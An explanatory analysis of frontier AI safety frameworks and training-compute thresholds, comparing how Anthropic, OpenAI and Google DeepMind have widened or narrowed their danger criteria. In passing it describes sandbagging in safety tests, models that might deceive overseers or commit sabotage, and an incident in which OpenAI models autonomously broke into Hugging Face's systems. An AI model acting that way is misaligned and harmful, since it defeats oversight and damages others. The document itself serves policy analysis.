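# Whether wider danger criteria flag too many frontier AI models

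## What does it mean to flag an AI model as dangerous?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available when they are released. The companies that build them test them for abilities that could help someone do severe harm. If a model has reached, or might have reached, a level of ability that the company described in advance, the company adds safeguards such as filters on requests, limits on access, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it). Flagging a model means treating it as having reached that level, whether or not anyone has shown that it has.

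In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that the company could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. This was a precautionary flag, which a developer gives because it cannot rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold.

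It is hard to discuss whether developers flag too many models without knowing what they decide when they flag one and how anyone could later find out that they were wrong.

### From threat scenario to safeguards

A developer sets out the rules for this decision in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. The developer starts with a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the steps where an AI model could help. Or they can start from what models can do and project how somebody might misuse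 it. Both methods produce an attacker, a goal, and the tasks on which the attacker would get stuck without help. In the Opus 4 case, the attacker Anthropic considered was a person or group with something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The biosecurity specialists it consulted thought a model would help such people mainly through repeated exchanges over a long period, and much less through any single fact.

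The developer uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in making, obtaining or using CBRN weapons. Anyone with a search engine already has some assistance, so developers look for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker who has funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. OpenAI compared its model with the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares these definitions and finds that all six companies' frameworks use slight variations on one core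 threshold, significant help for non-experts.

The next step is dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators can't test this directly by giving the model to a would-be attacker, so they use substitutes: question sets, simulated laboratory tasks, sessions in which biosecurity experts probe the model, and studies that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. According to the Forum's biosafety brief, one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the right combination of evidence remains unclear. People at the company therefore weigh the results and decide whether the model has crossed it.

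If a developer flags a model, safeguards follow. Anthropic's safeguards included more than a hundred security controls to protect the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. The developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. A flag is therefore seldom a ban, though it has that effect if the developer cannot build good enough safeguards.

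A more direct approach would be to limit risk itself. US aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider an equivalent for AI, such as a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They think such limits are more principled than capability thresholds, but nobody can yet estimate the numbers reliably. They therefore advise using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Since a capability threshold is a stand-in for risk, a model can cross it while adding little to actual harm.

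### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* emphasises the company's promise to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

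The general idea came from METR, a research organisation that was then called ARC Evals and was consulting with several parties on such policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommends "if-then" commitments, under which a developer must have specified protections in place or stop if tests find a given dangerous capability. METR expected this to appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who think the fear premature, because development would halt where tests found danger and continue where they didn't. METR pointed out that this argument holds only if the tests are accurate. It also raised the worry about excessive flagging from the start, doubting whether anyone could build measures that catch early warning signs "while not constantly sounding false alarms".

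In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are not legally binding. The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to assess whether their models had breached them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. By then California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds.

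### The four outcomes

A developer either flags a model or does not, and the model either has the dangerous capability that the threshold describes or lacks it.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer flags it** | Correct flag | Mistaken flag |
| **The developer does not flag it** | Missed risk | Correct clearance |

A mistaken flag burdens the developer and its users with safeguards against a danger the model does not pose. Testers can miss a risk if they test for the wrong things or fail to draw out everything the model can do, and the resulting harm may fall on people who never used the model.

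A precautionary flag can fall in either cell of the top row, because the developer doesn't claim to know whether the model has the capability. If the model turns out to lack it, the flag counts as mistaken in the table, but flagging the model may still have been the right decision given the evidence at the time. Critics who count mistaken flags and defenders who point to good reasons for caution can therefore both be right about the same model.

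### Three complaints with one name

People who say a safety system produces "false positives" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The complaint that fits the table is that the model lacks the capability in question. A critic might say, for example, that non-experts who use the model do not get significantly further towards a weapon, and that the developer misread its tests or was too cautious about them. This is a factual claim about the model, which further testing can in principle support or refute.

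A critic may instead grant that the model has the capability but object that reaching the threshold adds little real risk. The Forum's biosafety brief partly supports this objection. It notes that information alone may not get an attacker past the practical obstacles to a biological weapon, such as access to a laboratory and to dangerous materials, and concludes that crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. A related objection appeals to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. On this view, restricting a new model achieves little if a freely downloadable one gives the same help.

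*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare each new model with earlier AI systems, because the comparison can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset. Each of ten successive releases may add only a little risk, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline, guard against this drift but become outdated. A model compared with the tools of 2021 may be flagged for providing help that is now easy to find elsewhere. Testing the model cannot settle which type of baseline to use, because the dispute is about where the threshold should be.

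The remaining complaint is that safeguards block requests from users who mean no harm, which can happen even on a model that fully deserved its flag. Anthropic calls these errors "false positives" when it writes about its classifiers, and says they are inevitable. For example, it says its safeguards are not meant to stop someone from asking for the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, which is common knowledge, but that they often do. Blocked harmless requests are much easier to study than mistaken flags, because a popular model handles a huge number of requests and a developer can check a sample of the blocked ones, adjust the filter and check again. The developer can also exempt users it has vetted, as Anthropic does for some organisations. These steps can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, but they don't show whether the model needed the filter.

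### Why the truth rarely comes out

Sorting past decisions into the four cells of the table requires knowing which models really had the dangerous capability. For a flagged model, watching to see whether disaster follows is little help in finding this out.

Flagging an AI model as dangerous amounts to a claim about what people could do with it if it had no safeguards. The safeguards are there to prevent that, so the flag changes what happens next. Few people want to cause a mass-casualty event, and fewer have the means, so even a model that could help them might be on the market for years without incident. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of component failures, but AI developers have no such history. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when they do quantify risk, the numbers often come from consulting experts.

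A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has the capability, and that if it does, releasing it without safeguards would lead to a catastrophe with a probability of 1 per cent a year. After one year without a catastrophe, the observer should lower the 50 per cent to about 49.7. If the developer had added safeguards that cut the yearly probability to 0.1 per cent, the observer should lower it only to about 49.97. The absence of a disaster therefore does not show that a flag was mistaken, and the better the safeguards work, the weaker this evidence is. Nor does it show that developers were right to clear a model.

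More testing is the main substitute, and sometimes it gives an answer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After further evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). No attack had to take place for OpenAI to reach that view. Cyber capability is probably easier to confirm than biological capability, because testers can watch a model find and exploit an unknown flaw in software, but they cannot have a volunteer build a biological weapon.

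Testing is also hardest for models near a threshold, which are the ones people argue about. Anthropic reports that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Even perfect tests would leave some uncertainty, because frameworks use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and, as the Forum acknowledges in its brief, leave developers to judge how much that is. Two experts could accept every measurement of a model and still put it in different columns of the table.

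### Four ways in which criteria widen

A developer or regulator can widen the criteria for a flag in four ways.

- **More risk domains.** A framework that covers more kinds of harm gives each model more chances to be flagged: in METR's comparison Meta's covers two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's covers five, among them harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions).
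- **Lower cut-offs.** The domain stays the same and less ability is enough, as when Google DeepMind replaced a CBRN threshold that required the model to "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor with one that speaks only of "uplift" and extends to medium-resourced actors.
- **A shifted burden of proof.** The model stays under restriction until someone shows that it is safe, where before it went free until someone showed that it was dangerous: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), of November 2026, requires a model to pass a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and again before release.
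- **Broad proxies.** The rule relies on something easy to measure that tends to accompany dangerous capability, most often the amount of computation used in training: the EU's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps of a computer.

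Widening the danger criteria can lead to different errors, depending on what changes. Adding a domain or lowering a cut-off changes the definition of a dangerous model. A model that its developer had rightly cleared can then meet the new definition without having changed, and flagging it is correct under that definition. Anyone who objects has to argue that the new definition includes things that add little real risk. Shifting the burden of proof or using a compute threshold keeps the definition the same but flags models that nobody has shown to meet it. Critics can object that many of these models don't meet it, and better tests could show whether that is true. The two kinds of change overlap somewhat, because every new domain also brings new tests, and each test could mistakenly flag a model that has none of the listed capabilities.

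## Have the criteria become wider?

The published frameworks only partly support the claim that developers have widened their danger criteria, which is a premise of the complaint that wider criteria flag too many models. Google DeepMind has mostly widened its criteria. OpenAI dropped whole domains in 2025, and Anthropic widened its criteria at first but has mostly narrowed them since February 2026.

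One way to compare two versions of a clause is by which models each would flag. A change widens the criteria if the new version flags every model the old one did and others too. It narrows them if the new version flags only some of the models the old one did. If both versions flag the same models, the change only clarifies the criteria. If the new version drops some models and adds others, the effect is mixed.

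Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, lists every revision since the first version of September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the version of December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The table below covers changes to what counts as dangerous and to how much proof a developer needs before it clears a model, but not changes to the safeguards.

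| Date | Framework | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Autonomous self-replication leads only to more testing and preparation, no longer to safeguards | Narrows |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Widens |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from the thresholds, where preset tests used to decide | Widens |
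| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Fixed safety buffer dropped, testing interval extended from three months to six | Narrows |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Biosecurity domain extended to all CBRN weapons | Widens |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy domain dropped | Narrows |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | New levels for models that might deceive their overseers | Widens |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Second, higher CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Widens (upper level only) |
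| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | AI research threshold split into two levels | Clarifies |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion dropped | Narrows |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a research list without thresholds | Narrows |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the same list | Narrows |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added | Widens |
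| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | CBRN threshold lowered from significant assistance to uplift, and extended to medium-resourced actors | Widens |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Cyber threshold changed from a tenfold cut in attackers' costs to additional expected harm | Mixed |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Lower weapons threshold loses nuclear and radiological weapons and gains a minimum level of damage | Narrows |
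| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Higher weapons threshold extended beyond state programmes, but only for damage far beyond COVID-19 | Mixed |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work no longer counts | Narrows |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | New threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage | Widens |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Cyber operations dropped from a list of capabilities under assessment | None: no threshold before or after |
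| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No more rule that unclear cases count as over the threshold | Narrows |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | "Doubling" in the AI research threshold refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarifies |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Higher weapons threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts, but for less deadly weapons than before | Mixed |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold not met while overall progress is steady or slowing | Narrows |
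| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Models must pass a safety review before internal use and again before release | Widens |

### Anthropic's burden of proof

Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic made this change because preset tests might miss new risks or be "overly conservative". The change alone could therefore have led to more flags or fewer.

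Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4, has a rule for unclear cases that pushed the company towards flagging more models. If Anthropic cannot make the case that a model is below a threshold, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic warns of a possibly long period in which it can't show that models are close to a threshold but still can't rule out the risk. Anthropic therefore expected to give precautionary flags before it gave one to Claude Opus 4.

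Version 2.0 also loosened the testing rules. Version 1.0 had required a sixfold safety buffer, a margin in training scale between the models tested and the level thought dangerous. Anthropic replaced it with informal forecasts because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. The effect on practice was probably smaller than the new wording suggests. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

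Anthropic dropped the rule for unclear cases in version 3.0. It now promises regular Risk Reports in which it says whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

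Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI, every version up to 2.2 contained the promise to pause. The thresholds now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, next to Anthropic's plans for itself, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For chemical and biological weapons, it still plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4, so the narrower wording does not by itself exempt any model from them.

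### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

The lower of Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers significant help for non-experts. It is a later form of the threshold behind the Opus 4 flag. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called this level CBRN-3 and included nuclear and radiological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves those out and adds a requirement that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could help a novice make a chemical agent capable of killing a handful of people fell under the old wording but not the new.

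The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice. Version 2.2 covered models that could help moderately resourced state programmes, for example by raising a team of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" of any kind, but only with weapons that might do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

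Since version 3.3, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model would have to enable that team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

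The two wordings would catch different models:

| A model that can... | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| save an expert team months of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but not replace a leading specialist | Probably | No |
| replace the specialist in designing such a weapon, but not in producing or spreading it | Probably | No |
| replace the specialist throughout, for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 | No | Yes |
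| replace the specialist throughout, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening. He objects that it treats scarce expertise as the only bottleneck that matters. "Strictly" is too strong, because the new threshold is easier to pass in the case described in the table's third row. But the first two rows probably matter more in practice, because a model is likely to speed up experts well before it can replace the best of them.

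Anthropic says in its changelog that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", but in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the testing report published with the model) it calls the change a clarification. It argues that its earlier reasons for thinking a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model has not crossed the new one. This suggests that the new threshold is at least as hard to reach as the old one. To show that the two are equivalent, Anthropic would also need to show that any model below the new threshold was below the old one, and a model that merely speeds up experts is a likely counterexample.

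Anthropic's description has some merit, however. When it cleared Claude Mythos Preview under the old wording, it cited the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Those weaknesses are reasons to think that the model can't replace a leading scientist, but they are much weaker evidence that it couldn't significantly help one. Anthropic seems already to have been reading the old threshold in the new way, so the revision brought the text into line with its practice. The revision did not move any model out of CB-2, since Anthropic had found that neither Mythos Preview under the old wording nor Opus 4.8 under the new one reached it. Anthropic does say, though, that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise, and that uncertainty would have mattered more under the old wording.

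### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Version 1.0 included a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself. In version 2.0, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had described would not require stricter safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint and added a new threshold for models that speed up AI research, because rapid progress could outpace its ability to assess risks. Version 2.1 split this new threshold into two levels, a lower one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic and a higher one for models that dramatically sped up AI development as a whole.

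On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that level in version 3.0. A critic could fairly say that this looks like removing a threshold just before a model reaches it. The lower level had mainly added a duty to explain how Anthropic had contained the risk from models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 attaches a similar duty to a new threshold, for models that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic treats this threshold as applying to Opus 4.8 and some earlier models. The duty to make an argument about sabotage therefore covers more models than before, even though the research threshold now covers fewer.

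The higher level has also become harder to reach. Version 2.2 put the average pace of AI scaling from 2018 to early 2024 at about 35-fold a year, counting more computation, better algorithms and improvements made after initial training. A model reached the threshold if it led to two years of such progress in one. That means growth of 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Version 3.0 still required two years of progress in one, but readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading, which was easier to satisfy because doubling productivity need not double the pace of progress.

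Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic adds that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI capabilities had been growing ninefold a year, that other sources of progress would now produce only threefold growth, and that AI tools bring the total back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth is threefold growth twice over, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. It concedes that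 earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences might be sensible, but version 3.4 does not include any for AI research.

### OpenAI's shorter list

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has three domains, each with two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that it opens a new route without precedent. The thresholds come to roughly this:

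| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or devises and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
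| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running |

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is far below anything in Anthropic's version 3.4. But OpenAI's top level is higher than Anthropic's threshold, because OpenAI's speed test requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic requires it only to double.

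Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI removed several items from the list. The 2023 version included persuasion, and rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the capability.

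OpenAI has five criteria for including a domain. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, so a domain can be left off the list because nobody has a good test for it, even if the danger is large.

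OpenAI may put domains that don't meet the criteria on a list of research categories, which it studies but which have no High or Critical level. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication, long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction), and sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use). A model doesn't get a flag for a research category alone, but these categories can affect how OpenAI handles it. For example, if OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it may assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

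Gaps remain even in the domains that OpenAI kept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It warns that models might make human hackers vastly more productive before automating anything themselves, which a threshold based on automation could miss.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The two levels were still in use on 5 November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had placed its new hacking model one level above its predecessor. The clearest widening since 2025 is in the burden of proof, because OpenAI's new safety reviews also require stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

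### Capability or expected harm

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber thresholds so differently that the same model could meet one and not the other. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it has certain capabilities, which testers can show by giving it well-defended software and watching what it does. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording requires a model to help enough with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so it depends on conditions outside the model as well as on the model itself.

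Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 40 criminal groups could use a model, that it raises each group's yearly chance of a major success by 5 percentage points, and that each success costs $10 billion. The additional expected harm is 40 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $20 billion a year. If defenders then use the same model to find and fix flaws, the increase in each group's chance might fall to half a percentage point, and the additional expected harm to $2 billion a year. With a threshold of $10 billion a year, the model is over it before the repairs and under it afterwards. The repairs don't change the model's abilities, so if those abilities met OpenAI's wording before, they still do.

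Conversely, a model that writes convincing scam messages for millions of criminals might add a great deal of expected harm without ever finding an unknown software flaw. Neither wording is wider in every case, so the table counts Google DeepMind's change as mixed.

Defining a threshold by harm addresses one complaint about false positives, that a model can have a dangerous ability and still add little real risk. But it requires the kind of estimate that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think nobody can yet make reliably. Defining a threshold by capability avoids most of that estimating, but people can still disagree about the wording. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that a plain reading of the Critical threshold covered the attack. The expert said that a model had worked by itself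 over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Another expert pointed out that the wording left room for dispute, partly because it requires exploits "of all severity levels". However, the threshold has an alternative condition about novel attacks, which fits the first expert's description better.

### Which way the criteria have moved

Nine of the changes in the table widen the criteria and ten narrow them. Some changes matter more than others, so these totals prove little, but the pattern by domain and developer is clearer.

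Coverage of misalignment has grown most consistently. Google DeepMind added levels for deception, Anthropic added its sabotage threshold, and OpenAI put related abilities on its research list. Coverage of self-replication has shrunk in all three frameworks. The companies disagree about manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later, while Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them. They also disagree about nuclear and radiological weapons, which Google DeepMind added and the other two removed. All three still have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though Google DeepMind has made its threshold easier to reach and Anthropic has made its lower threshold harder to reach.

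Cybersecurity shows why a growing number of flags is poor evidence of wider criteria. No version of Anthropic's policy from 2.2 onwards sets a cyber threshold. OpenAI does set one, and in August 2026 it restated its Critical level in essentially the same words as in April 2025. Models had improved in the meantime, and weeks later OpenAI classified Astra as the first model to reach that level.

The claim that the criteria have become wider fits Google DeepMind best, since four of its six changes widened them. It also fits Anthropic's policy up to March 2025, but not later versions, where the sabotage threshold is the only clear widening. OpenAI has not widened the domains its criteria cover, but in 2026 it moved towards a burden of proof, the kind of widening that matters most for mistaken flags. Anthropic added such a burden to its policy in 2024 and removed it in 2026.

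## How many models does a training-compute threshold catch?

A legal threshold for training compute catches more models every year, even if its text stays the same, because developers keep training more models above it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that about 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 at the time. A developer's safety framework, by contrast, usually flags more models only if the developer rewrites it or interprets it more cautiously.

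### Why laws start with compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but testing for that is slow and expensive, and nobody can do it before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the number of chips it plans to use and how long it will run them. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, calls compute a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it generally do better on benchmarks.

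*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Because most risks vary continuously, a model just under a threshold may be no safer than one just over it.

A high limit also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But the paper assumes that governments will raise the limit over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems.

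A fixed training-compute limit soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about twice the EU's limit. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about fifty times the limit.

Companies can also do many more training runs of a given size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. With a million H100s, a company could train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at the same time.

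### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning first project how much computation will be available for AI each year. They assign only a share of it to training, since developers also need computation to serve users. They then distribute that share over models of different sizes and count the models above a given training-compute threshold.

A made-up example shows why the number of models above a fixed threshold rises. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in one year. Two-fifths goes to 2 models of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, two-fifths to 20 models of 2 × 10²⁵, and one-fifth to 100 models of 2 × 10²⁴. Later, developers have ten times as much compute and divide it in the same proportions among the same number of models, so every model is ten times as large.

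| New models in a year | Before | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 | 122 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 22 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 22 | 22 |

In this example, developers train the same number of models each year, and the fixed limits still catch far more of them. In reality, the number of models may also grow.

Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶, with a median of 81. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. The totals are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the year before. If the threshold instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast would be about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

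Kumar and Manning extrapolate from current trends and say the numbers may grow quickly if those trends continue. They count only released models, which leaves out any model a company uses only internally, however capable. The result depends heavily on how developers divide their compute. If the developers in the example had put everything into the largest size, they would have trained 5 models in the first year, all above 10²⁵, instead of the 22 under the original split.

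Epoch's projection from May 2025 instead starts with spending on the largest training run, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then adds assumptions about how many notable models developers will release and how close their training compute will come to that of the largest run. "Notable" covers models that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. The median scenario gives about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if spending levels off and rises to 528 if AI proves very profitable and more companies compete at the frontier.

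If the number of models grows steadily between Epoch's two median figures, it would reach about 120 at the start of 2029. That is well above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but within their range. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's records of past models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### The count so far

The newest itemised count, by Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It lists another 22 that Epoch thinks used less, though it can't rule out that they reached the threshold. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, which is not on the list, also has an estimate above that level.

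This count is too old to test a forecast for 2028, but it shows how much the pace would have to increase. From GPT-4's release to mid-2025, developers added about 15 models a year above 10²⁵. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median would take nearly 40 a year from then on, and even the bottom of their range would take 20. Reaching the median for the 10²⁶ limit would take more than 20 a year, and there were almost none in the first two years.

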